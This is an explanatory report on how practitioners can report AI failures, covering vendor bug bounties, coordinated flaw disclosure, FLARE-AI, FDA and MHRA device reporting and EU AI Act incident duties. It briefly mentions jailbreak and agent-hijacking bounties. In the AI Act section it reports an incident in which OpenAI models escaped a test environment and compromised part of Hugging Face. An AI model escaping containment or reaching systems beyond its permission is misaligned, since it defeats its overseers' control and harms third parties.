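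Microsoft's *Copilot Bounty Program* typically pays nothing for reports of content problems, but a user can still file them in the portal for security researchers by selecting "AI derived harm". Microsoft also asks for the conversation's ID, which the user gets by typing "/id" into the chat. With the ID, engineers should be able to find the exchange without relying on the doctor's memory.

For Microsoft 365 Copilot, the version many employers buy, Microsoft listed inaccurate content among the problems that typically earn no bounty, and offered the same alternative. The bounty program ran for a month, in February and March 2026, and was open only to participants in a hacking event. It is less clear how Microsoft handles such reports outside the event. Microsoft also tells researchers to report flaws in OpenAI's models directly to OpenAI, but a doctor cannot tell whether the model or Microsoft's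 software dropped the "no".

In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty that comes closer to the doctor's problem. It covers abuse and safety risks that don't count as security vulnerabilities, but most of it concerns attackers, account manipulation and AI agents that take harmful actions. In one category, attacks that use hidden text to hijack a user's agent must work at least half the time. An error that appears in one summary out of 30 would fall far short of a similar standard.

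The terms also let OpenAI consider other flaws case by case if they create a direct path to user harm and there are "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A doctor can show how a wrong allergy entry could harm a patient, but would find it much harder to show that a discrete repair exists, because that requires knowing why the model drops negatives. If the cause is a badly worded instruction in a scribe, the repair is discrete, but the scribe's vendor would have to make it.

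Safety bounties are fairly new. In August 2024, Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* reported that no technology company had a formal process for paying outsiders who found safety flaws in chatbot outputs. Since then, developers have directed much of the money toward finding flaws that could enable the most dangerous misuse. In July, OpenAI (2026) raised its top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one that defeats all its biological safety questions. The form in Anthropic's *Public Vulnerability Reporting* accepts only universal jailbreaks that draw out information about biological threats.

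### Experts who are invited in

Developers pay much closer attention to people they have asked to test a system. Before and during the release of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025, staff from the UK's AI Security Institute met OpenAI teams about once a week. The institute submitted more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to product changes. OpenAI also set up special versions of its systems to make testing easier.

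Developers also consult subject experts. Anthropic has outside specialists test its models on topics covered by its usage policy. In 2025 OpenAI published HealthBench, a set of 5,000 test conversations about health, with scoring criteria written by 262 physicians. A panel of physicians can bring clinical judgement into a model before release, and its members know whom to contact when they find a problem. But the developer picks the members and usually the questions. The panel doesn't help an outside doctor who notices a new error in an ordinary clinic unless a member takes up the case.

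### Why developers keep the scope narrow

Piao and colleagues collected the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI problems. Eight vendors cited a lack of demonstrable impact, seven said the behaviour was expected, and five said the problem couldn't be reproduced. Four accepted the risk as low, and two said there was nothing they could patch directly. Amazon described some of these issues as matters of responsible use with no clear effect on security.

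The argument about patching is serious, because a security engineer can close a hole in a program and check that it has gone, while fixing a model that drops negatives may require new training that affects everything else it does. OpenAI told bounty hunters that such problems usually need substantial research. Kotsovinos and Flynn make a similar case for the feedback button, saying that it records the model version and user context Google's safety teams need for diagnosis, and that the remedy is training across the whole model. SecurityWeek also quoted Google as saying that a reward programme isn't the right format for content problems.

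The number of reports and the potential for abuse probably matter too, though developers write less about them. Anyone can get a language model to make mistakes, so paying for each one would attract many nearly identical claims. Anthropic pays only the first person to report a given vulnerability, and only once for each underlying cause. It also reserves the right to close false or purely theoretical reports written by AI. Security researchers consulted for FLARE-AI, the reporting system developed by Longpre and colleagues, warned that reports of small variations on one prompt could overwhelm a reporting system.

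These are good reasons not to pay doctors for each error they report, but vendors should still count the errors. Piao and colleagues recommend a separate system for reporting and tracking content problems, rather than adding them to vendors' bounties. Discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the roughly 320 public incidents they linked to vendors in their sample, yet only 5% of vendors accepted reports of such problems. The incidents come largely from press coverage, so the 41% may partly reflect what journalists find newsworthy.

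### Private notice, repair and publication

Security researchers and software companies have developed coordinated disclosure over decades as a way to handle newly found weaknesses. The finder tells the company privately, the company gets time to repair the fault, and then one or both publish the details. OpenAI (2025) aims to acknowledge a report within three business days. Its staff then check the finding, ask the reporter to keep it confidential while they work on a fix, and agree on a publication date. Its disclosure policy covers technical security and explicitly excludes hallucinations.

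Secrecy makes sense for a security hole because an attacker could use the details before the repair is ready. That reason doesn't apply to a scribe that occasionally omits the word "no". The fault endangers patients, and the quickest way to protect them is to tell every doctor who uses the scribe to check the allergy line. Keeping the fault private for 90 days would delay that warning.

The process also depends on everyone agreeing when the fault is present and when it has gone. Longpre and colleagues note that machine-learning models have no clear line between an exploited and an unexploited state. A problem may also be impossible to reproduce after an update. If an error occurs only occasionally, a few clean test runs would not show that the update had fixed it.

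Practitioners should be careful about agreeing to keep a failure confidential. Anthropic asks researchers not to mention a vulnerability to any third party until they have its written confirmation, though they can report similar problems to other companies. The request probably doesn't cover hallucinations, since the programme excludes them. Even so, a doctor should inform the hospital, and any regulator that needs to know, before using a security portal, and should not let the developer's terms delay a warning to colleagues.

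Some researchers have proposed *coordinated flaw disclosure*, which adapts the process for disclosing security holes to other kinds of problems. Longpre and colleagues describe a trial at the DEF CON 32 hacker convention in 2024. Participants received a document describing the model's purpose and scope, and had to support their claims with statistically valid evidence. An independent panel settled disputes between participants and the developer.

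This standard suits occasional errors better, because the reporter has to show how often the model fails rather than make it fail on demand. A single doctor with two bad notes would still struggle to meet it, but a hospital that checked several hundred notes could, and could also answer a vendor who insisted that the error was a one-off.

### Legal protection for people who test

A person who probes a company's system may break its terms of use or a computer misuse law. Many companies therefore offer a *safe harbour*, a promise not to take legal action against people who test in good faith and follow the rules. Piao and colleagues found safe harbours in 67% of the policies that mentioned AI and 18% of those that didn't.

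Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research, but it alone decides what counts as good faith. It requires testers to avoid harming systems or violating anyone's privacy, and it forbids attaching threats or demands for payment to a disclosure. Microsoft also applies a legal safe harbour to its bounty.

A doctor who reports an error met in ordinary work hasn't attacked the system, so they seldom need the protection of a safe harbour. It becomes relevant if the doctor runs hundreds of test cases through a chatbot. Company safe harbours mostly cover the search for security vulnerabilities, and the same programmes exclude clinical mistakes, so it is uncertain whether a systematic search for such mistakes would be protected. A developer's promise also doesn't bind anyone else, so the hospital could still discipline the doctor for using patient data in the tests, and a privacy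 regulator could still investigate. Written permission from the hospital and the vendor is a better safeguard for this kind of testing.

### One form for many recipients

The doctor may not know which of these channels to choose, and experienced AI researchers have the same trouble. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found five recurring problems. Four of the systems belonged to OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and the other eight to security bodies, incident databases and similar organisations.

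The first problem is that people who want to report a failure can't easily find the channels or learn what will happen to their report. Many of the researchers interviewed didn't know about the reporting options at OpenAI and Anthropic. Only three of the 12 reporting systems accepted anonymous reports, which matters to a doctor who fears blame for having missed an error. Anthropic has since closed its programme, which was one of the three, and now sends people to its public bounty instead.

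Reporting systems also differ in what they accept and how they classify it. Some accept only security vulnerabilities and others only incidents that have already caused harm, so a near miss could qualify for neither.

The forms also differ in the information they collect. The shortest form, for OpenAI's bounty, has seven fields. The longest has 53 and comes from MITRE, a US non-profit that studies attacks on AI systems. Most have a field only for the model's name or leave further details to free text. Developers said they also need the version, the user's location, and whether the person reached the model through a website, a programming interface or another company's product.

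The fourth problem is that reports tend to stay with the developer that receives them. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers publish them or share them with competitors, even when several models could have the same flaw. Someone who wants to alert three developers usually has to fill in three forms. Anthropic argued in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers should disclose significant risks and remedies to one another. It also belongs to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that announced plans in 2026 to extend its information sharing beyond its members. Neither Anthropic's proposal nor the Forum's plans are evidence that companies would share a report about a clinical error with one another.

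Few of the systems tell people what to do when the evidence may be illegal to possess, as with sexual images of children.

Their remedy is FLARE-AI, an open-source form for reporting any kind of flaw. It opens with three yes-or-no questions: whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone could use it maliciously, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. If the answer to the third is yes, the form stops the normal process and shows guidance on contacting the right authorities. The doctor with the near miss would answer no to all three, and the form would classify the report as a hazard.

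Later questions depend on earlier answers, and only six of up to 30 fields are compulsory. At the end, the reporter can download the report or choose recipients, and the software sends it to them in a format their systems can read. The software can suggest developers, security agencies and incident databases as recipients, based on the model named in the report. Several organisations have committed to connecting their systems to the software.

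For a practitioner, FLARE-AI's most useful feature may be that one report can reach several recipients without the reporter having to learn each one's rules. But the routing depends heavily on naming the right model, and if a doctor selects "unknown", the software has much less information to work with. Longpre and colleagues leave to future work flaws that pass through a supply chain, as a scribe's may. FLARE-AI also doesn't prepare reports in the form that particular regulators require. It keeps no central store of reports, so some other organisation would have to look for patterns across them.

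Longpre and colleagues consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations between June and August 2025. The largest groups were 14 academics and nine people from AI developers, and the rest came from bodies such as security agencies, incident databases and bounty platforms. The list includes no hospital, school, newsroom or professional association. The team acknowledges that most of the organisations were North American or European, but the lack of practitioners matters more for this report.

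Some of the feedback would still help practitioners. Academics pointed out that reporters often can't know whether training data or a hidden prompt caused a fault. They also said a problem may look minor for one person but be severe across millions of users, so the form now asks about the two kinds of severity separately. Security researchers tested early versions by reporting flaws they had already found, which exposed confusing terms and missing options. Nobody has yet measured whether FLARE-AI leads to more reports, faster sorting or more fixes.

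### What developers publish about their responses

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish a target of three business days for acknowledging a security report. These targets don't apply to reports of hallucinations, and they don't show how quickly the companies answer. Piao and colleagues found response commitments in 65% of policies that mentioned AI, but they studied the wording of the policies, not what happened to reports.

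Google publishes how much it pays researchers who report problems, and by October 2025 it had awarded more than $430,000 for AI-related findings, according to Kotsovinos and Flynn. Expert Insights' *Google Launches AI Vulnerability Reward Program With Payouts Up To $30,000* reported that Google paid 660 researchers nearly $12 million across all products in 2024. The payments show that Google accepted some findings, but the figures don't include how many reports it received, how many it rejected or how long repairs took.

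None of the four developers appears to publish how many reports it receives of errors in medicine, teaching, law or other practitioners' fields, how quickly it responds or how many errors it fixes. Canvas Medical's account of its clinicians' comments is a rare exception among smaller vendors. Without such figures, a doctor who hears nothing back can't tell whether the developer found no fault, quietly fixed one or never read the report.

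Outsiders can find out a little by testing the reporting channels. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, an advocacy group, did field research on ChatGPT's reporting system and concluded that it fell short of basic expectations, according to MLex's *ChatGPT’s reporting system fails to protect child users, advocacy group warns*. Hospitals that use the same AI scribe could learn more by pooling their support tickets, if their contracts allow it. They would see how long the vendor takes to answer and whether it has told each hospital that no other customer has the problem.

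## Reporting a failure to a health regulator

A health regulator can compare complaints from many hospitals and require a manufacturer to investigate, which no single hospital can do. But the FDA and the MHRA have these powers mainly over medical devices, so the first step is to check whether the law counts the AI product as one. A program that looks for pneumonia on chest X-rays is a device, but the scribe that dropped the "no" probably isn't.

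### Which products count as medical devices

In the United States, software is a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose, treat or prevent disease, but the 21st Century Cures Act excludes several kinds. *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for legislators, lists the exclusions, which include software for administrative support, keeping patient records, and storing or displaying certain data. The FDA has no authority over functions outside the definition.

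The exclusions don't name AI scribes, but a vendor can argue that a tool that only drafts a note for a doctor to sign is administrative support or record-keeping. The law applies to each function separately, so a scribe that also suggests a diagnosis could be a device for that function but not for others. The MHRA takes a similar approach to some scribes in Britain.

General chatbots usually fall outside device regulation for a different reason. The developer sells the chatbot for general use and doesn't claim it diagnoses or treats anything, and a doctor asking it about a dose doesn't change that intended use. According to the Congressional Research Service, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device based on generative AI as of June 2026. In March, the FDA gave RecovryAI's app for patients a "breakthrough" designation, which speeds up review but doesn't permit sale.

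Decision support software is the hardest to classify. Software that analyses an X-ray is a device, but software that recommends an antibiotic to a doctor may not be, provided it lets the doctor independently review the basis for the recommendation. It is debatable whether anyone can do that with a language model, because the model can produce a plausible explanation that has little to do with how it reached its answer. The Congressional Research Service describes the FDA's latest guidance on decision support and wellness products as somewhat deregulatory.

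If a product falls outside the FDA's definition of a medical device, its developer has no duty to send complaints to the FDA, and the hospital has no duty to file a device report. Even a death that followed an AI scribe's error in recording an allergy might never enter the FDA's device records. What happened to a doctor's warning would depend on the hospital, the vendor and the contract between them.

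These rules may change. In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. The paper describes several ways to monitor these devices after sale, and the FDA accepted comments on it until 19 October. Congress has also told the agency to report on whether it needs new powers to oversee AI devices in use.

A practitioner can look up a product on the FDA's public list of AI-enabled devices, which had about 1,450 entries in June, but the agency says the list is incomplete. The hospital's technology owner can ask the vendor for the product's FDA clearance number or, in Britain, its MHRA registration. If nobody can settle the question quickly, the practitioner should file a report anyway and let the regulator decide. A vendor that advertises a diagnostic tool without authorisation may be breaking the law, which is also worth reporting.

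### Reporting in the United States

The FDA's rules put different duties on different people.

| Who reports | Death | Serious injury | Malfunction without injury |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician or patient | Voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary |
| Hospital | To the FDA and the manufacturer, within 10 working days | To the manufacturer, within 10 working days | Voluntary |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer, within 30 days | To the FDA and the manufacturer, within 30 days | To the manufacturer, within 30 days |
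| Manufacturer | To the FDA, within 30 days | To the FDA, within 30 days | To the FDA, within 30 days, if a recurrence would be likely to cause death or serious injury |

Manufacturers must report certain high-risk events within five working days. If a hospital doesn't know who made the device, it sends the serious injury report to the FDA. Nursing homes and outpatient diagnostic centres have the same reporting duties as hospitals, but ordinary doctors' offices do not.

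A guide to coding device reports from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF, 2026) describes an AI program that failed to flag pneumonia in a 73-year-old patient with chronic lung disease. Diagnosis and treatment came late, and the patient went into intensive care. In the United States, the hospital would have to report such an event to the manufacturer, which would have to report it to the FDA. But this only happens if someone at the hospital connects the late diagnosis with the software.

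If a radiologist had caught the pneumonia in time, the hospital would have no duty to report the near miss. The manufacturer might have to report it, because the same failure could seriously injure another patient, but that duty would begin only when the manufacturer learned of the event. A radiologist who wants the near miss on record should therefore write to the manufacturer as well as telling the hospital.

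The radiologist can also report the failure directly to the FDA through its MedWatch reporting programme. Chen (2026), in *FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS)*, names Form 3500 as the voluntary form for health professionals, patients and carers. The reporter doesn't need the employer's permission or proof that the software caused the event. The form lets reporters ask the FDA not to give their name to the manufacturer. The FDA also removes the identities of the reporter and the facility before it publishes a report, according to its *MDR Data Files*.

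Most of the facts that matter for AI belong in the free-text description, because the form's other fields have no obvious place for them. The radiologist should write that the product uses AI and give the software version, the program's output, the correct finding and how the hospital established it. The version can be decisive, as in the pneumonia example, where the fault appeared only in version 2.3, after an update meant to improve the detection of other conditions. The FDA also lets some manufacturers make planned changes without a new application, so the software in use may differ from the version the agency reviewed.

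A device manufacturer that receives a failure report about another company's device must forward it to the FDA, so a report sent to the wrong manufacturer should still reach the agency. This rule doesn't apply to a language-model developer that makes no medical devices.

Few clinicians seem to use the voluntary route. RAPS, a professional society for people who work in regulation, says manufacturers file more than 95% of device reports. Most of the public record of device problems therefore comes from companies describing their own products.

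### Reporting in the United Kingdom

In England and Wales, practitioners can report device problems, including software faults, to the MHRA through the Yellow Card website or app, though some don't know this. Anyone can file a report, including patients, and a suspicion is enough. Health staff in Scotland and Northern Ireland report to their own national incident centres.

The reporter chooses the option for a medical device, names the product and its manufacturer, and describes the event and its effect on the patient. As in the United States, the reporter should include the software version in the description and mention that the product uses AI. The reporter should also keep the reference number and add it to the hospital's own incident record, so that investigators can match the two. The hospital should preserve the images, logs and settings, since a supplier can overwrite software.

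A software failure can be hard to recognise as something to report. According to Citeline's *MHRA Issues Guidance On Recognizing And Reporting Medtech Software Adverse Events*, the MHRA considers indirect harm the most likely result of an incident with medical software. If a program misses a fracture, for example, the harm comes later, when the patient walks on the broken bone. A practitioner used to reporting burns from faulty equipment may not think of a wrong answer on a screen as a device incident.

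Manufacturers in Great Britain have had tighter deadlines since June 2025. They must generally report serious incidents within 15 days, but a death or an unexpected serious decline in health within 10, and a serious public health threat within two. A Yellow Card doesn't replace a report to the manufacturer, because these deadlines run from that report.

For a scribe that isn't a medical device, the main routes for reporting a failure are the hospital's incident system and the vendor. If the scribe does more than transcribe and summarise, or if it is unclear whether it is a medical device, a Yellow Card is also worth filing.

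### The FDA's new database

For decades the FDA kept device reports in a database called MAUDE, short for Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience, and reports about drugs, vaccines and other products in separate systems. On 11 March 2026 it launched the Adverse Event Monitoring System, or AEMS, to replace them. The FDA said it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. The new system covered drugs, vaccines and cosmetics from the start, and devices were due to be added by the end of May.

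It is unclear whether MAUDE's data has moved to AEMS. Chen, writing on 4 June, treated the move as complete. But in July the FDA was still telling users that the data "will become available" in AEMS during 2026, and MAUDE's own search page was still online. *Capitol Forum Analysis of June MAUDE Data* (2026), published on 15 July, also described MAUDE as a database with monthly updates. It is therefore safest to search both systems for earlier reports about a device.

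*Adverse Events Centralized*, an analysis by the law firm Morgan Lewis, points out that the change doesn't affect who must report or when. But it should make reports easier to access. MAUDE's search covers only the last ten years, while AEMS is meant to include device reports back to 1986, display them as charts and add new ones almost immediately. A radiologist could then check within minutes whether other hospitals had reported the same fault last week. The FDA also plans to use AEMS for complaints about companies' misconduct and for whistleblower reports.

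Faster publication won't make failures caused by AI much easier to identify. FDA's *About Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) Database* lists the fields that the public can see, and none of them shows whether a device uses AI or which software version was running. The American Hospital Association has complained to the agency that the reporting variables leave out risks specific to AI. It suggested adding variables for an algorithm's stability and for differences between its training data and the patients it is now used on.

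In the pneumonia example, IMDRF gives the event the code for a false negative result, which would apply equally to a faulty blood test. Two further codes, C1010 and D19, do identify AI. They record that the investigation found a problem in the AI's training or validation. The program had been trained on too few elderly patients with several illnesses, and it classified patterns common in chronic lung disease as normal variation.

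The FDA uses the same families of codes, but a clinician can't assign C1010 or D19, because only an investigation of the software, usually by the manufacturer, can establish such a cause. MAUDE's public fields include the codes for the device problem and the patient's symptoms, but not the codes for the cause. Unless AEMS publishes the cause codes, outsiders will have to keep finding AI reports by matching product names or reading the descriptions.

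FDA staff also have to read the reports, and they receive more than two million about devices each year. In February 2026, Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* reported that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in one of the agency's key device units had been laid off or had chosen to leave since early 2025. Two former employees said the workload of some device reviewers had nearly doubled. A government spokesperson replied that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to any other product and is still recruiting.

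### What researchers have found in the reports

MAUDE is public, so researchers have been able to study what people report about AI devices. Their main difficulty has been finding the relevant reports. One team started with 508 products that earlier reviews had listed as using machine learning, searched for reports from January 2015 to October 2021, and checked that each device did use machine learning. They ended up with 266 reports about 25 devices.

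A single mammography device accounted for 184 of the 266 reports. Manufacturers filed 241 reports, hospitals and similar facilities 11, and volunteers 14. In 82% of the cases, the main problem was the data going into the algorithm, for example because a scanner stopped partway through. Only 25 reports, about 9%, were mainly about an error in the algorithm's processing.

Only 18 reports described mistakes in using the devices, but 10 of those described harm to a patient, compared with 33 of the 248 reports about faults in the device. People may report a user error only when it hurts someone, so this doesn't prove that user errors are more dangerous in practice. The reports also included just 11 near misses. Clinicians presumably catch far more errors than that, so MAUDE can't show how often they do.

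These figures are now five years old and predate the wide use of generative AI. In 2024 Ratwani and other researchers at MedStar Health published a more direct test in *npj Digital Medicine*. They read 429 reports about AI devices and found that AI might have contributed to the event in 108 (25%). Another 148 (34%) didn't contain enough information to tell. Clinicians could help reviewers decide such cases by recording the software's output and the correct answer.

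A search of the reports the FDA held by November 2024 found 489 about the 691 AI devices the agency had cleared between September 1995 and July 2023. They described 458 malfunctions, 30 injuries and one death, and together they covered just 36 of the devices. The search probably missed some reports, because it matched them to devices by FDA clearance number, which many reports omit.

*A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Cohen, 2025) examined the reports on about 950 AI devices approved between 2010 and 2023. Most of the reports were about two products, so an average across all AI devices would mostly describe those two and would be a poor guide to others, such as a program that reads chest X-rays. Cohen concludes that the existing system isn't sufficient for assessing whether AI devices are safe and effective.

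A high number of reports can also mean that a company is looking carefully for problems. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a 2026 analysis by Hardian Health, a consultancy that advises device makers, counted 137 reports for software that simulates blood flow in the heart. Most came from a manufacturer that regularly reviews its own results and reports possible misses. Hardian found no reports or recalls for 244 other stand-alone AI devices, including 83 programs that alert doctors to urgent scans and 32 that look for signs of cancer.

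Hardian considers three explanations: nobody uses these products, they never fail, or nobody reports the failures. It settles on the last, which seems right for most of the products, since even a good detection program misses some cases. The rules may be part of the reason. The FDA defines a malfunction as a device's failure to meet its specifications or perform as intended. If a manufacturer has said that its program finds 95% of fractures, it can argue that a missed fracture is among the expected 5% and not a malfunction. A hospital would have to count cases to show that the program misses many more than that, so a single report would not be enough.

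In the most recent large count, Reuters found at least 1,401 reports filed between 2021 and October 2025 on devices in the FDA's AI list. At least 115 mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. The total is nearly three times the 489 in the earlier count, but the two searches covered different devices and years, so the difference doesn't show that AI devices are becoming more dangerous.

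Some of the reports that Reuters read show how little information a regulator may get. One said that Sonio Detect, which helps to analyse ultrasound images of a fetus, mislabelled structures and associated them with the wrong body parts. It didn't say that any patient had been harmed. The product's owner, Samsung Medison, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue". Another 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. Medtronic reviewed all 16 and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to how the data appeared on screen, but declined to explain fully what had happened in each. Medtronic can check such claims against the recordings, which readers of MAUDE don't have.

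MAUDE also undercounts events. Some manufacturers may combine several events in one summary report. The FDA said it had ended this practice in 2019 but continued to allow it through exemptions it didn't make public. *Medical device makers have gotten worse at disclosing when their products harm* (Kenner, 2026) described a study of these summaries in *The BMJ*. Of the summary reports, 57% described an event without identifying a problem with the device or its use. Another 11% wrongly stated that they covered a single event, which hid nearly 12,000 events. The study covered all medical devices, so it doesn't show how many of the missing events involved AI.

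### Recalls and missing clinical tests

A recall is stronger evidence than a report, because the company has acknowledged a problem and acted on it. A software recall is often an update or a warning to users, and the product may stay on the market.

Of the 691 devices cleared by July 2023, 40 had been recalled a total of 113 times, mainly because of software. Recalls were much more common among devices with at least one adverse event report (14 of 36) than among those without one (26 of 655). This comparison can't establish that the reports led to the recalls. A manufacturer that discovers a fault may file the reports and start the recall at the same time, and a widely used device tends to have more of both.

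A later study in *JAMA Health Forum* found 182 recalls involving 60 of the 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024. According to AHA's *Keep an Eye on Clinical Validation Gaps in AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, the most common causes were diagnostic or measurement errors, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University, who led the study, said the "vast majority" of the recalled devices had not gone through clinical trials.

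Manufacturers bring most AI devices to the American market through the 510(k) route, which requires them to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale but doesn't require tests on patients. Early failures are therefore plausible, since hospitals may be the first to try the software on a wide range of patients. Untested devices are common among all AI products, so many recalled devices would be untested even if testing made no difference. But the study found recalls concentrated in products without clinical validation. This doesn't establish that trials would have prevented the recalls, because tested and untested products may differ in other ways.

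Of the 950 devices, those authorised in 2023 and 2024 had little time to fail before the study ended. The study also left out software updates that companies didn't label as recalls, so a vendor that fixed an error this way would appear to have had no problem.

### The TruDi navigation system

The TruDi Navigation System shows surgeons where their instruments are inside a patient's head during sinus operations. In 2021 its seller, Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to the software. The AI identifies parts of the patient's anatomy and calculates the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses.

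By then, the device had been on sale for about three years, and the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury. Reuters found that the agency had since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people from late 2021 to November 2025. In most of these cases, the system had allegedly shown surgeons the wrong position for their instruments. In one, a surgeon punctured the base of the patient's skull. In two others, patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

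Both of those patients have sued in Texas, alleging that the AI contributed to their injuries. One claims that the surgeon warned Acclarent before the release that there were problems to resolve, and that the company then rushed the technology to market with a goal of only 80% accuracy for some of it. If that is true, a practitioner's warning reached the company in time but did not stop the release. Reuters could not establish whether the surgeon gave the warning. The surgeon was also a paid consultant to Acclarent, and so had much better access to the company than most users have.

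Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits, which were still under way in February 2026. It says it only distributed the system and did not design or make it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that the reports "do nothing more than indicate that a TruDi system was in use" when an adverse event occurred. Integra also said no credible evidence showed that the system or its AI had caused the injuries.

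Integra is right about the reports. They rose from fewer than three a year to roughly 25, but if surgeons were using the system nine times as often, the rate per operation would hardly have changed. Lawsuits and publicity can also prompt people to report events they would once have ignored, and the FDA sometimes receives several reports of one event. For reasons like these, the FDA warns against using device reports to measure changes in event rates over time. Even a real increase wouldn't show that the AI was the cause, since another part of the software might have changed in the same update, or the company might have begun selling to less experienced surgeons.

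The AI may still be unsafe, and a sharp rise in reports after a software change, many of them describing the same kind of error, is a good reason to investigate. Investigators would need the number of operations surgeons performed with each version and the logs from the operations that went wrong. They could then run both versions on the same recorded cases and check the positions each one displays against the patients' scans. The manufacturer and the hospitals hold most of that material. Some evidence filed in one of the lawsuits may be relevant, but a court order keeps it from the public.

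## Reporting a failure to other regulators

Outside medicine, few practitioners have a regulator as specialised as the FDA. A teacher dealing with an unfair exam-scoring program, or a driver whose car brakes for no reason, has to find an authority whose powers cover the failure. Most of these authorities accept reports from anyone, but few are obliged to reply. The table shows the main reporting routes as of December 2026.

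| Authority | What it covers | Who may report | Who must report | Deadline | Can it change the system? | Does the reporter hear back? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| National market surveillance authority (EU) | Breaches of the AI Act by most AI systems | Anyone | Developers of high-risk systems, in practice not before December 2027 | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure | Yes | Depends on national procedure |
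| AI Office (EU) | Products built on the developer's own general-purpose model; AI in the largest online platforms | Anyone | Developers of the most capable models | 2 to 15 days | Yes | Reference number, and a notice if out of scope |
| Office of Emergency Services (California) | Critical safety incidents with frontier models | Anyone | Frontier developers | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | No duty to reply |
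| Federal Trade Commission (US) | Deceptive or unfair business practices | Anyone | Nobody | None | Yes, by order or settlement | Rarely |
| State attorney general (US) | Breaches of state consumer law | Anyone | Nobody, for ordinary AI errors | None | Yes, by lawsuit or settlement | Varies by state |
| Road safety regulator, NHTSA (US) | Vehicle safety defects | Anyone | Makers and operators named in its order | 5 days for serious crashes; monthly for some others | Yes, by recall | Reference number; formal petitions get a decision |
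| Data protection authority (EU, UK) | Use of personal data | The person concerned; others can send a tip | Organisations that suffer a data breach | 72 hours | Yes | Yes, for the person concerned |
| Equality body (EU, UK) | Discrimination | Usually the person affected | Nobody | None | Varies, often through a court | Varies |

### What the EU AI Act requires companies to report

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as software that scores exams, sorts CVs or rates people's credit. The developer of such a system (the "provider" in the Act) must report any serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. This national body polices products on sale.

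Article 3 of the Act, quoted in DLA Piper (2025), defines a serious incident as one in which the system "directly or indirectly" leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Outside medicine, the rights category probably matters most. A recruitment program that marks down women's CVs, for example, could cause a serious incident without injuring anyone.

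Under Article 73, the developer must report as soon as it has established a causal link between its system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one, and no later than 15 days after it learns of the incident. The limit is ten days for a death, and two days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure. The developer must then investigate, and must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the inquiry. The authority has seven days to take appropriate measures, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 73*. For medical devices, the Act adds only a duty to report breaches of fundamental rights, because device law already covers physical harm.

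Under Article 26, a deployer such as a school or employer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the developer, then the importer or distributor and the authority. If it has reason to think that normal use of the system may endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer and the authority and stop using the system. This second duty applies even if no harm has happened, so it could cover a near miss. But a school can act only on failures it knows about, so the process starts with a teacher's internal report.

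These duties have little practical effect in December 2026. In July, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed most of the high-risk rules, including Article 26. The postponed rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as exam scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 73 was not postponed, so it formally took effect on 2 August 2026. However, it binds only developers of high-risk systems, and the rules that decide which systems are high-risk were postponed. Hennis (2026), in *AI Incident Reporting Starts Below The Serious Incident Line*, also concludes that high-risk reporting is not yet live.

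The European Parliament and Council exempted high-risk systems that go on sale before the new dates, unless their design later changes significantly. A company that sells one copy of an exam-scoring program in time can keep selling the same model under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. Products built on language models change often, so many may lose the exemption, but companies and authorities could easily disagree about which updates are significant.

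The Commission's guidance, due by 2 August 2025, is also late. The Commission released a draft and a reporting template that September and took comments until 7 November, according to its *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, but no final version seems to have appeared. Companies need one because the Act leaves much to interpretation. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* criticises the Act for being vague about how to decide which incidents are serious.

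Developers of the most capable general-purpose models already have a separate duty to report serious incidents to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on such models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) says that OpenAI told the office about an incident in July 2026 in which its models escaped a test environment and compromised part of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. A wrong line in a medical note or a wrongly flagged essay would almost never be reported to the office under this duty.

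### How a practitioner can complain under the AI Act

Any person or organisation with grounds to think that someone has breached the Act may complain under Article 85, even if the breach didn't affect them. According to the text reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*, the authority must take the complaint "into account" and handle it under its own procedures. Article 85 sets no deadline and gives the complainant no right to a decision.

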